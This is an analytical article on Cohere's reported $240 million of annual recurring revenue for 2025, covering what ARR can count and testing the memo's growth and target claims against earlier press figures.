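# Cohere's $240 million of annual recurring revenue in 2025: what the figures mean and how to judge them

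## What Cohere told its investors in February 2026

Cohere is a Canadian company that builds large language models, AI software that reads and writes text, and sells them to businesses and governments. In a February 2026 memo to investors, it reported about $240 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR) for 2025, above its target of $200 million. ARR is the yearly value of a company's subscriptions and other repeating revenue on a given date. No accounting standard defines it, so each company decides what to count. Cohere is a private company with no public audited accounts, so much of what outsiders know about its 2025 finances comes from this memo, which the American business broadcaster CNBC saw and reported on.

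### The company and its products

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. All three studied computer science at the University of Toronto, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. Gomez, who is chief executive, and Frosst came from Google Brain, then Google's AI research division. According to Quartz's *What is Cohere*, Gomez co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design most language models have used since. Cohere has no consumer app like OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its customers are organisations, many of them in finance, healthcare and government, where rules about data are strict.

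Cohere's main models do two jobs, searching and writing, and customers tend to use them together. Suppose a bank employee asks which of the bank's loan contracts allow early repayment. Embed, a search model, has already turned each passage of those contracts into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same to the question, and the search software fetches the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. Rerank then sorts those passages by relevance to the question. Cohere designed it to work on top of a customer's existing search system, so the bank doesn't have to rebuild its index. Command, the family of text-generating models, writes the answer from the best passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It makes an invented answer less likely because the model works from the bank's own documents as well as from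 what it learned in training.

North is the product that ties these models together. It is a platform for AI agents, meaning programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. As BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North* describes it, employees create their own agents by typing instructions, and the agents then take on chores such as writing reports or summarising documents. Cohere opened North to all customers on 6 August 2025, about seven months after giving a few of them early access. SiliconANGLE's *Cohere launches its North AI productivity platform into general availability* (2025) names Dell and the Royal Bank of Canada among the early users. North was thus on general sale for less than five months of the year that the memo covers. (By December 2026 Cohere was also using the name for a family of translation and coding models. The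 plans in the memo concern the platform.)

Where Cohere's models run matters as much to its business as what they do. In a private deployment, the customer runs the model on its own servers or in a cloud space that only it uses. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, the customer is responsible for the hardware in both cases. A bank, for example, can buy servers and GPUs (the processors that AI models run on) for its own premises, or rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The bank's data never leave its own environment, and Cohere promises on its sales page, *Private deployments*, that it has "zero access" to what customers process. On-premises systems can also be air-gapped, or physically cut off from any outside network.

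The alternative is a managed cloud service, where a cloud company looks after the machines and the customer sends requests. This is less work, as Cohere acknowledges in its *Deployment Options Overview*, but it gives the customer less control. Private deployment is easier because Cohere's models need fairly little hardware. Command A, released in March 2025, needs only two GPUs, so a customer can host it without owning a data centre.

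### The claims in the memo

CNBC reported five numbers from the memo, including ARR of $240 million and a target of $200 million, which Cohere beat by a fifth. ARR is the yearly rate at which a company is earning recurring revenue at a given moment, so the $240 million is not the amount Cohere took in during 2025. A fast-growing company earns a good deal less over the whole year than its December ARR.

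By Cohere's account, growth was more than 50% quarter over quarter "throughout 2025", in CNBC's words. Each quarter is compared with the one before it, so the gains compound, and a company that grew by exactly 50% four times running would finish at about five times its starting size. "Throughout" might mean that every quarter cleared 50%, or only that the average did. The claim most naturally refers to ARR, because it comes straight after the ARR figure in CNBC's article, but Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere tells investors its revenues have hit US$240M rate*, a briefing for the Canadian business outlet The Logic, took it to mean sales. The two can move quite differently, since a contract may add to ARR on the day the customer signs it and bring in revenue only over the following months.

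The remaining numbers concern gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. For a company that runs AI models for customers, computing is usually a large part of that cost. Cohere said its gross margin averaged around 70% in 2025, which left about $70 of every $100 in revenue for research, sales, administration and everything else. It also said the margin had risen by 25 basis points from the year before. That is a quarter of a percentage point, or 25 cents on every $100 of revenue.

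The margin was therefore practically unchanged. It is odd that the level is given as "around 70%" but the change to the nearest hundredth of a point, because the rounding in the level could easily be larger than the entire change. A steady margin is still respectable for a company whose business multiplied over the same period, provided that Cohere classified its costs the same way in both years.

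Cohere used these figures to argue that its "capital-efficient model" sets it apart from its rivals. It said that it earns most of its revenue from software, which customers can run through managed cloud services or on their own hardware, so it avoids much of the cost of infrastructure. It can then spend "more aggressively" on research and on winning customers. Cohere also described itself as "insulated from the speculative excesses surrounding the broader AI market" because it adds computing power only in proportion to demand. The contrast is with frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models and commit enormous sums to data centres before the customers have arrived. Gomez has made much the same case in public. As Hemmadi summarises it, he thinks Cohere's business is more sustainable because it has no consumer app to support and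 its commercial clients pay for the computing.

This argument is reasonable for the cost of running models but weaker for the cost of training them. Cohere has to pay for training regardless of where its customers run the models, and companies normally record that expense as research, which gross margin excludes. A company could therefore have a 70% gross margin and still need a lot of outside money. In October 2026, Cohere (2026) announced the initial close of a funding round with a target of C$7 billion.

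The rest of the memo, as far as CNBC reported it, was about Cohere's prospects. The company planned to keep expanding in Europe during 2026 and to build out North. It expected another year of "rapid growth" but gave no figure. It also told investors that its sales pipeline was growing as organisations in regulated industries chose it for secure AI. A pipeline consists of deals that a company hopes to close, so none of it is revenue yet, and companies differ a lot in how likely a deal must be to close before they include it.

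### How the figures became public

Cohere wrote the memo for its investors and did not publish it. CNBC viewed the document, quoted a few sentences and paraphrased the rest, without explaining how it got access. Hemmadi's briefing and TechCrunch's *Cohere’s $240M year sets stage for IPO* (Bellan, 2026) both appeared on 13 February. They took their numbers from CNBC, as did BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*, so all this coverage depends on CNBC's account of one document. Cohere declined to comment on the figures to BetaKit and The Logic.

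Other sources tend to repeat the $240 million figure without clearly labeling it as ARR. TechCrunch's headline referred to a "$240M year". The research firm Sacra, on its page *Cohere*, lists $240 million as Cohere's revenue for 2025 and explains only in the text below that the number is ARR. Sacra calls it an estimate, but it matches the memo exactly, and the page also mentions the "internal $200 million target", so both numbers likely came from the February coverage. TechCrunch and Sacra are probably repeating CNBC's number, so they don't independently confirm it.

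Cohere had handled earlier figures in a similar way. In May 2025 it told Reuters that its annualised revenue had doubled since the start of the year. Annualised revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. One unnamed person provided the dollar amount, $100 million, as Wang reported in *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus*, and a Cohere spokesperson declined to comment on it. The same month, Cohere told The Information that its monthly revenue had doubled since December, again without giving dollar amounts. The company seems willing to state growth rates on the record, while the press gets the dollar amounts from other sources.

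### What an investor memo can establish

CNBC's report is good evidence that Cohere told its investors these things, and fairly good evidence that the numbers are true in whatever sense Cohere meant them. Inventing the numbers would be a foolish risk, because investors can sue a company that misstates its past results to them, and Cohere will ask them for money again.

The figures depend on how Cohere defined them. Auditors check recognised revenue, which a company has earned in a period under accounting rules, but they have no comparable standard for ARR. Gross margin comes from the accounts, but managers have some freedom in deciding which costs count as direct, and CNBC did not report which costs Cohere included. Cohere also chose which numbers to put forward. CNBC reported no net loss, cash balance, customer count or renewal rate from the memo, though some of these may be in it. Cohere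 probably made a loss, since Gomez said at a Bloomberg conference in October 2025 that he was aiming for profitability by 2029, according to BetaKit.

Cohere's statements about the past also deserve more trust than its statements about the future. In 2023 it told investors to expect $450 million of sales in 2024, but by February 2025 it was on track for about $70 million a year, as Hemmadi (2025) relayed from The Information in *Cohere misses revenue forecast as adoption lags expectations*. A bad forecast is not a false statement, and many people in 2023 were wrong about how quickly businesses would buy AI, but the miss is a reason to take the $240 million more seriously than the promise of "rapid growth" in 2026. It is also a reason to ask when Cohere set the $200 million target, since a company that has just fallen far short may well set a lower one.

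An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, would clear up much of this, because Cohere would have to publish audited statements first. In August 2025 Cohere announced that it had hired François Chadwick as chief financial officer. He had been acting finance chief at Uber and had helped to lead its IPO. Gomez said in October 2025 that he hoped to list Cohere "soon". Canadian taxpayers now have an interest in the answer too, because the federal government announced in November 2026 that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere's shares.

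Outsiders have no audited accounts, but they can test the memo against earlier press reports, what is known of Cohere's contracts, competitors' figures and the terms on which Cohere has since raised money. What would Cohere have had to count as recurring to reach $240 million? Does growth of more than 50% a quarter fit the earlier revenue figures? Who are the customers, and how easily could they leave? Does the 70% margin come from running models cheaply, or mostly from customers paying for the chips, and how does it compare with the margins at Anthropic and OpenAI? Does Cohere really need less capital than they do? What would it have to show before it could list its shares, and how much should an investor pay for each dollar of its ARR?

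## How to find out what "annual recurring revenue" counts

ARR began as a simple sum for companies that rent out software by subscription. The company takes one month's subscription revenue and multiplies it by 12:

ARR = monthly subscription revenue × 12

A company that sells yearly contracts can get the same result by adding up the annual fees of all contracts in force. *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* ("Is ARR really the golden metric for AI companies?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives three conditions under which this sum is a fair basis for valuing a company: customers keep renewing, switching suppliers is expensive for them, and serving one more customer costs almost nothing.

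Two other measures often go by the same three letters. Annualised revenue starts from everything the company earned in a recent period, whether or not it will recur:

Annualised revenue = revenue in the period × number of such periods in a year

Contracted ARR adds customers who have signed but are not yet using the product. The venture capital firm Bessemer's definition, which TechCrunch's *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups* (2026) cites, also has companies subtract the business they expect to lose:

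Contracted ARR = ARR + yearly value of signed contracts not yet live − expected cancellations and reductions

Recognised revenue looks back over a whole period, whereas the other three are yearly rates at a moment in time.

### One contract measured four ways

Suppose an insurer signs a three-year contract with an AI supplier in December 2025. The subscription costs $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month, and starts when the software goes live on 1 March 2026. The insurer also pays a one-off installation fee of $300,000, which the supplier earns in March, and $20,000 a month in usage charges. The supplier expects the insurer to stay for the full term.

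| Measure | End of December 2025 | End of March 2026 | End of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARR (subscription only) | $0 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Contracted ARR | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Annualised revenue (latest month × 12) | $0 | $5.04 million | $1.44 million |
| Recognised revenue (year to date) | $0 | $0.42 million | $1.5 million |

At the end of December the supplier has a signed contract but no income from it, yet it can already report $1.2 million of contracted ARR. If the supplier leaves out the word "contracted", the insurer looks like a paying customer.

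Multiplying March's revenue by 12 gives a figure that is too high. The installation fee falls in the same month as the first subscription payment, so the result is $5.04 million, more than the insurer will pay over the entire three years ($4.62 million). A careful finance team would take the fee out first and get $1.44 million, which is still above the ARR because it assumes the usage charges will continue.

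The contract could also have uneven prices. If the insurer pays $500,000 in each of the first two years and $2.6 million in the third, the total is still $3.6 million and the average $1.2 million a year. But the supplier collects less than half that average in each of the first two years, and the insurer may well try to leave or renegotiate before the third. TechCrunch describes steep early discounts like these as one way to inflate contracted ARR.

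### The choices behind the figure

A company can raise its ARR by counting customers on a trial as lasting ones. *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'* (Garfinkle, 2025), a Fortune article, describes a defence start-up whose founder claimed $325,000 of ARR. When an investor asked about the big contract behind that figure, the founder said it was a two-week pilot and that the customer was expected to keep paying. A former employee of another start-up told TechCrunch that the company had included a year-long free pilot in its ARR. The signed contract would show whether a customer has committed to anything after the trial, and the invoices would show whether it has paid.

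Annual recurring revenue will understate what a heavy user pays if the company leaves out usage fees, and overstate it if the company annualises a busy month. In an extreme case, OpenAI's finance chief put the annualised rate of its advertising business at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). To see how much usage a company has counted, an analyst would want each customer's monthly billing records, with the guaranteed minimum separate from charges above it.

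Including services such as installation, training and consulting overstates ARR, because most of that work ends. In *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses*, an article for The Information, Palazzolo reports that some AI start-ups include one-off consulting fees. (SaaS, or software as a service, is the subscription model that ARR came from.) Cohere has to decide which of these fees to count, because part of its pitch is tailoring models to individual customers. Order forms usually list such work separately, and audited accounts often split revenue into subscriptions and services.

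Exit clauses are harder to classify. One investor told Garfinkle about start-ups that announce a million-dollar yearly contract that the customer can cancel after three months without giving a reason. Counting the full million raises ARR and isn't obviously wrong, since many customers who could leave never do. The termination clause shows what the customer has promised. For the company as a whole, audited accounts normally include "remaining performance obligations", the value of signed work still to be delivered, which generally leaves out any period that the customer could cancel without penalty.

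The date and length of the period used to calculate ARR matter most when a company is growing fast, because a later, shorter period gives a higher figure. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, told investors in August 2026 that its ARR had passed $800 million. Its managers later acknowledged that they had multiplied one week's revenue by 52, according to Huxiu. An ARR of $800 million implies about $67 million a month, or 3.4 times the monthly average in MiniMax's accounts for the first half of the year. Its competitor Zhipu gave two figures, about $1.6 billion based on the whole of August and over $2 billion based on only the last week. A table of monthly revenue is enough to show the difference.

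Companies that sell through partners also have to choose between counting what the end customer pays and counting only their own share. In October 2026 OpenAI told prospective investors that its annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, two months after the press had widely reported $68 billion. The larger figure included partners' gross revenue, according to a source cited by Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. Cohere has had deals with Oracle, McKinsey and Accenture to offer its models to their clients. The same choice could therefore affect its ARR, and the partner agreements would show whether it does.

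An investor with access to Cohere's records could check most of this with one spreadsheet listing each contract's start date, yearly fee, minimum commitment and exit rights. The fees should add up to the reported ARR, and those from live contracts should match the monthly invoices. CNBC's article on the memo doesn't define ARR, so outsiders can't tell which of these choices Cohere made.

### How far AI start-ups have stretched the term

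In April 2026 Scott Stevenson, chief executive of the legal AI company Spellbook, wrote on X that many AI start-ups were breaking revenue records with "a dishonest metric". TechCrunch then interviewed more than a dozen founders, investors and finance professionals, who confirmed that start-ups commonly inflate the ARR they announce, usually by reporting contracted ARR as ARR. One investor had seen companies whose contracted ARR was 70% higher than their actual ARR, and much of the extra revenue was unlikely ever to arrive. An employee at another company said its marketing material claimed $50 million of ARR when the true figure was $42 million.

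Six venture capitalists also told Garfinkle in September 2025 that founders were counting pilots, one-time deals and inactive contracts as recurring revenue. *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR* (Palazzolo) describes start-ups that pitch investors on contracted ARR or even on their sales pipeline. In October 2026, *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) reported that founders and investors were questioning whether companies clearly separated active business from contracts that had not yet produced sales.

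This reporting is good evidence that the practice exists, but not of how common it is. Many of the sources are anonymous, and nobody has checked a representative sample of start-ups against their accounts. Several of the named critics run legal AI companies in a crowded market, where they lose customers and recruits to competitors that inflate their figures. They therefore have a motive to complain, but they are also well placed to notice inflated figures.

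Cohere's memo was written for investors, so it is probably more reliable than a boast on social media. A company has less to gain from exaggerating to people who may be able to check the figure. In the $50 million case, the employee said that investors could see the correct figure in the books. This is only modest reassurance, though, because several people told TechCrunch that investors often know about the exaggeration and say nothing, since a company that seems to be succeeding attracts staff and customers.

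ARR is also useful. Garfinkle explains that when most subscription software had a fixed price per user, companies and investors broadly agreed on what the terms meant. Typically 80% to 90% of the value of signed contracts turned into ARR, few customers left, and investors could predict a company's growth fairly well. The venture capital firm Intel Capital still calls ARR the core metric for AI subscription businesses in *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent*, despite the warning in the title. The firm sees predictable revenue as a measurable sign to investors that a young company's product is selling.

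The main advantage of ARR is that it is available sooner than audited revenue, which may not appear until months after the year ends. Someone deciding in February whether to invest needs to know how much customers are paying now. Recognised revenue alone would make a fast-growing company look much smaller than it is, and a shrinking one look larger.

ARR probably suits Cohere better than it suits companies that mainly charge developers for each request, since those developers can switch to a cheaper model the next day. Cohere told Reuters in May 2025 that most of its revenue came from long-term contracts, and a bank that has installed a model on its own servers can't replace it quickly. But installation takes time, so if Cohere counts customers from the day they sign, private deployment widens the gap between its ARR and its actual income.

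### What securities regulators require

Regulators let companies use their own measures but expect them to explain what those measures mean. *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020), published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the Federal Register, covers the section of a company's filings in which managers explain the results. A company that reports a performance metric there should generally define it, show how it calculates it, and say why it is useful to investors and how managers use it to run the business. The company should also consider disclosing any estimates or assumptions behind the number if investors would be misled without them.

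The SEC also says that a company that changes how it calculates a metric from one period to the next should consider explaining the difference, the reason and the effect on the numbers, and may need to restate the old figures on the new basis. Such disclosure would be valuable from a company whose reported measure has changed from "annualized revenue" to "annual recurring revenue". The SEC's examples of metrics include same-store sales and revenue per user but not ARR. However, the SEC states that the list is incomplete, and ARR is plainly the same kind of measure.

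Canada's rules are stricter in places. The Canadian Securities Administrators, the umbrella body for the provincial and territorial regulators, adopted them in *National Instrument 52-112 Non-GAAP and Other Financial Measures Disclosure*, which took effect in August 2021. A "non-GAAP financial measure" adds or removes something compared with the nearest figure in the accounts, which follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The company has to label it as non-GAAP, give the official figure at least equal prominence, warn that other companies may calculate the measure differently, and publish a reconciliation that shows step by step how to get from one number to the other. A "supplementary financial measure" is, roughly, a regularly reported figure that does not alter the accounting in this way. The company only has to label it clearly and explain what it contains.

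The rules don't specify which category ARR belongs to, but the regulators' *Companion Policy 52-112 Non-GAAP and Other Financial Measures Disclosure* (2023) gives an example from retail. Same-store sales are a supplementary measure if the retailer takes them straight from its accounting records, and a non-GAAP measure if it strips out the effect of exchange rates. By the same reasoning, a company that multiplies a month of recognised subscription revenue by 12 has a good argument that its ARR is supplementary. Contracted ARR looks more like a non-GAAP measure because it includes sales that the accounts leave out. The company would then have to publish a reconciliation with its revenue, which would show how much of the figure came from customers who were not yet live.

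None of this applied to Cohere's memo. The Canadian rules cover a private company's documents only if they are both public and part of certain transactions, such as a prospectus or a listing application, and the SEC's guidance is for companies that file reports with it. A coming change in accounting standards is unlikely to help much. Canadian Securities Administrators (2025) proposed adapting their rules to IFRS 18, an international standard that takes effect for financial years starting in 2027. The standard requires companies to disclose some of their own performance measures in a note to the accounts, but only subtotals of income and expenses, such as adjusted profit. ARR is not such a subtotal, so it will probably stay outside the audited notes.

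### Estimating what Cohere earned in 2025

Press reports have used different terms for Cohere's revenue. In March 2024, *Canadian AI hopeful Cohere raising money at US$5B valuation* (Hemmadi, 2024) gave an annualised revenue run rate of $22 million. Wang wrote "annualized revenue" in May 2025, and CNBC wrote "annual recurring revenue" (ARR) in February 2026. The change to ARR might be only a matter of wording, or Cohere might have switched to a measure that includes contracts not yet live.

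If the terms mean the same thing, we can make a rough estimate of Cohere's recognised revenue for 2025 from the reported levels. These were about $50 million at the start of January, $100 million in mid-May, $150 million on 21 October and $240 million at the end of the year. If we assume steady growth between these dates, the average annual rate for each period is halfway between its starting and ending levels. Multiplying each average by the fraction of the year it covers, then adding the results, gives the estimate.

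| Period in 2025 | Average yearly rate | Days | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to mid-May | $75 million | 134 | $28 million |
| Mid-May to 21 October | $125 million | 159 | $54 million |
| 21 October to year end | $195 million | 72 | $38 million |
| Whole year | | 365 | $120 million |

This illustrative calculation, not a reported figure, suggests that Cohere's 2025 revenue was around half of its headline ARR. It assumes that all four levels measure the same thing, that customers were already generating revenue at the reported rate, that business grew steadily between the dates, and that one-off fees were small. It also treats $240 million as the level on 31 December, although CNBC reported only that Cohere reached it "last year".

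Some of these assumptions barely change the estimate. Sacra estimates ARR of $62 million at the end of 2024, and starting from that figure adds only about $2 million. If instead the $240 million was contracted ARR and 80% of it was live, the low end of the old software norm, the estimate falls only to about $116 million, because the change affects just the last ten weeks of the year.

A delay that affected every figure would lower the revenue estimate far more. If every reported figure included newly signed customers, and each customer took three months to go live, revenue in 2025 would reflect the contracts in place between October 2024 and September 2025. If we fill in the 2024 months with a straight line from the $22 million of March 2024, the estimate drops to about $85 million.

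When a customer runs software on its own machines, accounting rules often require the supplier to recognise most of the licence fee as soon as the customer can start using the software, even if the licence lasts for years and the customer pays in instalments. Cohere said private deployments made up roughly 85% of its business in May 2025. If many of those contracts were multi-year licences of this kind, Cohere could have recognised considerably more than $120 million in 2025 without collecting any more cash.

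## Checking the growth rate and the target against earlier figures

Cohere told investors in a 2026 memo that it grew by more than 50% a quarter throughout 2025 and beat a target of $200 million. Outsiders can check both claims against revenue figures that reporters have published since early 2024. Most of those figures come from anonymous sources, but the sources spoke to different reporters at different times, and nobody in 2024 could have adjusted a figure to fit the memo.

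### Revenue levels since 2023

At the end of 2023 Cohere was generating about $13 million of annualised revenue, according to The Information, whose source had seen the company's pitch to investors. By March 2024 Reuters had a figure of $22 million, which Hemmadi repeated. A month later, Goldman (2024), in *Meet Cohere, Canada’s AI ‘underdog’ that could soon be worth $5 billion*, put the rate at the end of March at about $35 million, citing an unnamed source briefed on the company. The University of Toronto's *Nvidia, Salesforce double down on Canadian AI startup Cohere* also gives $35 million, from an unnamed source who could easily be the same person.

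Gomez's remarks support the earliest figures. He told Goldman in April 2024 that Cohere had grown "over 60%" in the first ten weeks of the year, which is consistent with the 69% rise from $13 million to $22 million. The $35 million is harder to explain, because Cohere would have had to grow by 59% within a few weeks and then add only another $15 million to $27 million in the remaining nine months of the year. Several customers may have signed at the end of the quarter, or March may have included one-off income, which multiplying by 12 would count as if it came in every month.

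Victor's *Why OpenAI Challenger Cohere Fell 85% Short of Its Revenue Forecast* reported that in February 2025 Cohere was on pace for $70 million a year. Wang reported $100 million in May. BetaKit's *Aidan Gomez says Cohere could IPO “soon” as company holds secondary sale* gave a figure of $150 million from Gomez's October interview at a Bloomberg conference in London. The last figure for the year is the $240 million that CNBC found in the memo.

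The check depends most on Cohere's annualised revenue at the end of 2024, for which there are two figures. Cohere told Reuters that its annualised revenue had doubled by May 2025, which implies about $50 million at the end of 2024. Asplund estimates $62 million in *Cohere at $150M ARR*, a note for Sacra.

| Date | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $13 million | The Information, from a person who saw the investor pitch |
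| March 2024 | $22 million | Reuters, relayed by Hemmadi |
| End of March 2024 | About $35 million | Goldman, from an unnamed source |
| End of 2024 | About $50 million | Implied by Cohere's statement to Wang |
| End of 2024 | $62 million | Estimate by Asplund |
| February 2025 | $70 million | Victor |
| May 2025 | $100 million | Wang, from an unnamed source |
| October 2025 | $150 million | BetaKit, from Gomez's interview |
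| End of 2025 | About $240 million | CNBC, from the investor memo |

The switch from "annualised revenue" to "ARR" in these sources may be only loose wording. Reuters described the $100 million as annualised revenue in May 2025, and by August Capital Brief, a business news site, was already calling the same figure ARR in its coverage of Cohere's funding round.

### Does growth of more than 50% a quarter fit?

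If Cohere grew by at least 50% in all four quarters, working backwards from the memo gives the highest level at which it could have started the year:

$240 million ÷ 1.5⁴ ≈ $47 million

Cohere's statement to Reuters implies a starting figure of $50 million, very close to the $47 million that growth of 50% a quarter would require. Growing from $50 million to $240 million takes 48% a quarter. The two-point shortfall is too small to matter, since CNBC wrote "roughly" $240 million and "doubled" is also approximate. A company that went from $47 million to just over $100 million would also say that it had doubled.

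Growing from Sacra's figure of $62 million to $240 million in four quarters requires a growth rate of only 40% a quarter. At 50% a quarter, Cohere would have reached $314 million.

It isn't clear whether Cohere began the year at $50 million or at Sacra's estimate of $62 million. The February figure favours Sacra's estimate. If Cohere grew from $50 million to $70 million by February, it grew by 40% in at most two months, then took about three more to grow by another 43%. A start near $60 million would make the growth steadier. But Cohere stated on the record that it had doubled, and twice $62 million is $124 million, which a person familiar with the company would hardly describe as crossing $100 million. The company's own statement is probably the better evidence, and it is also more favourable to the memo.

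The larger problem is that growth was uneven over the year. Cohere took about 19 weeks to add its first $50 million of 2025 and 23 weeks to add the next $50 million, then added $90 million in the last ten weeks. Those increases are equivalent to quarterly growth rates of about 60%, 26% and a little over 80%.

A smooth growth curve between the reported levels, starting from $50 million, gives a rough estimate of Cohere's annual recurring revenue at the end of each quarter. The growth rates below are rounded to the nearest five percentage points because the dates of the reported levels are too vague for more precision.

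| End of | Estimated level | Growth in the quarter | Amount added | Steady 50% path to $240 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $50 million | | | $47 million |
| March 2025 | $80 million | 60% | $30 million | $71 million |
| June 2025 | $113 million | 40% | $33 million | $107 million |
| September 2025 | $143 million | 25% | $30 million | $160 million |
| December 2025 | $240 million | 70% | $97 million | $240 million |

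If "throughout 2025" means that growth exceeded 50% in every quarter, the reported levels contradict it, whatever the starting level was. Cohere was at $70 million in February, so it was presumably no lower than that at the end of March. It was at $150 million on 21 October, so it was presumably no higher than that at the end of September. It therefore grew by a factor of at most 2.14 over those two quarters, while 50% growth in each would have required a factor of 2.25. Growth must have fallen short of 50% in at least one of them, unless one of the press figures was wrong, out of date or on a different basis from the others.

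### How the claim could still be true

The simplest explanation is that Cohere gave an average. The four estimated growth rates in the table average 49%, and a slightly lower starting level would raise that above 50%. "Throughout 2025" is CNBC's paraphrase, not a quotation from the memo, so CNBC could have dropped the word "average" from a statement about average growth over the year.

Another possibility is that the $150 million was already out of date when Gomez was on stage. Executives like to quote the last round number they passed. A company growing steadily by 50% a quarter towards $240 million would have passed $150 million in mid-September and reached about $174 million by 21 October, so a five-week-old figure would explain the gap. It would also make growth at the end of the year look much less abrupt. But the strict reading would still only just be possible, because Cohere could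 have been at no more than $71 million at the end of March, having already reached $70 million in February, and would have had to start the year at $47 million or less.

The 50% might also describe something other than ARR. Hemmadi took it to mean sales, but that reading doesn't fit the estimates well. On the curve used for the table, revenue earned month by month would have grown by about 55%, 30% and 45% in the last three quarters of the year. Revenue could have grown faster if Cohere recognised several large licence fees at once, but such fees would also make growth more erratic, and so less likely to exceed 50% in every quarter. The amount of new ARR added each quarter doesn't fit either, since on these estimates it was flat at around $30 million for nine months and then tripled. Another measure, such as the value of new contracts signed or the use of North, might have grown by 50% every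 quarter, but nobody outside Cohere has seen those figures, so there is no way to check.

If Cohere had kept to its May-to-October pace for the last ten weeks of the year, it would have finished at about $180 million, roughly $60 million short of the $240 million figure. A late rush of contracts is common for companies that sell to large organisations, because customers' departments often have budgets to use up by December and the supplier's sales staff have annual quotas to meet. North had also gone on general sale in August, and a bank that began considering it then might well have signed in November. If the customers are big banks and governments, it would not take very many contracts to add $60 million a year.

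Cohere's invoices for January 2026 would show whether those late customers were already paying, since $240 million of live subscriptions should bring in $20 million a month.

The most likely explanation seems to be that quarterly growth averaged about 50%. That would mean Cohere said nothing false and someone repeated its figure slightly wrong. But the growth was not steady. Cohere grew at half the claimed rate over the summer and then had an exceptional fourth quarter, so an investor who used the memo's figure to project 2026 would have been badly wrong.

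### The $200 million target

Capital Brief reported in August 2025 that Cohere was aiming for $200 million of ARR by the end of the year. The target was public more than four months before the deadline, so Cohere didn't choose it afterwards to fit the result. By October, a source had also told BetaKit that Cohere was on track to bring in $200 million "in revenue this year". The source most likely meant the same year-end ARR, because Cohere could hardly have earned $200 million over the whole of 2025 when its yearly rate was still $100 million in May and $150 million in late October.

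The difficulty of the $200 million target depends on when Cohere set it. If Cohere set it in January, when annual recurring revenue was $50 million, revenue had to quadruple in a year, or grow 41% a quarter. If Cohere set it in May, when the figure was already $100 million, revenue only had to double in seven and a half months, or grow about 32% a quarter. Either would be an ambitious plan for most software companies.

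Cohere beat its $200 million target by $40 million, but only with the same burst of late business that lifted its growth rate. On 21 October it still needed to grow by a third in ten weeks to reach the target, and at its summer pace it would have missed. The result also depends on what Cohere counted. If one dollar in six of the $240 million came from customers who had signed but weren't yet live, the live figure was exactly $200 million. If 80% to 90% of the total was live, the old norm for software companies, the live figure was between $192 million and $216 million, which could be below or above the target. Cohere may have set the target on the broader basis as well, in which case it beat it fairly.

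In 2023 Cohere showed investors a pitch deck that projected $444.3 million of annualised revenue by December 2024, according to BetaKit's *Cohere revenue reports paint mixed picture of growth*, which cites The Information. The $240 million Cohere reached at the end of 2025, a year later, was 54% of that. Hemmadi described the projection as sales for the whole of 2024, which would be more ambitious still, because a growing company needs a much higher annualised rate by December to take in that much over the year. The headline miss of 85% compares the forecast with the $70 million of annualised revenue in February 2025.

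Cohere was at $13 million when 2024 began, so it would have had to grow 34-fold in twelve months to reach that figure, but it grew only about four- or fivefold. In March 2024 it told investors it had more than $300 million of potential contracts that could close before December, according to The Information's reporting in Hemmadi. Its annual rate rose by between $37 million and $49 million over the whole year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the $300 million may have been the total value of contracts lasting several years. Even so, only a modest part of that pipeline can have turned into revenue on schedule, which is a reason for caution about the growing pipeline described in the 2026 memo.

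Cohere answered that the growth had come late. Josh Gartner, its head of communications, told The Information in May 2025 that the company was now seeing the "hockey stick" it had expected, a sharp upturn after a flat period, "albeit slightly later than originally expected". Gomez had similarly told Goldman a year earlier that businesses had spent 2023 on small experiments and were only now moving them into everyday use, where they would need far more from Cohere's models. He also said that growth was continuing to accelerate. If the figure of $35 million for March 2024 is right, growth instead slowed to between about 13% and 21% a quarter for the rest of that year.

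The change that followed is more convincing than the explanation. In the third quarter of 2024 Cohere shifted its focus to private deployments, and in a year-end memo Gomez said it would build tailored models for businesses rather than larger general ones. Wang reports that Cohere's growth sped up in early 2025, after this shift. A delay of a quarter or two is consistent with the new strategy having caused the faster growth, since large organisations take months to approve a supplier, but it doesn't prove it. Cohere might have sped up anyway, because demand was rising across the whole industry. Asplund reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew fivefold in the first seven months of 2025 with quite a different approach.

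"Slightly later" was also optimistic. Cohere grew more slowly in the five months after Gartner's remark than in the five months before it, and growth picked up sharply only at the end of the year.

### Growth since the memo

Cohere told investors to expect another year of "rapid growth" in 2026, which can be partly checked against a later figure. *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026) reports that when the company announced its funding round on 29 October 2026, it said its ARR had grown by more than 165% in the year to the end of September. A Chinese report, *Cohere正在推进一轮大规模融资，估值超200亿美元* ("Cohere is raising a large round at a valuation above $20 billion") (杨, 2026), gives the same percentage. Neither gives the ARR in dollars. Sacra has added the September growth rate to its page on the company but still shows $240 million as the latest ARR.

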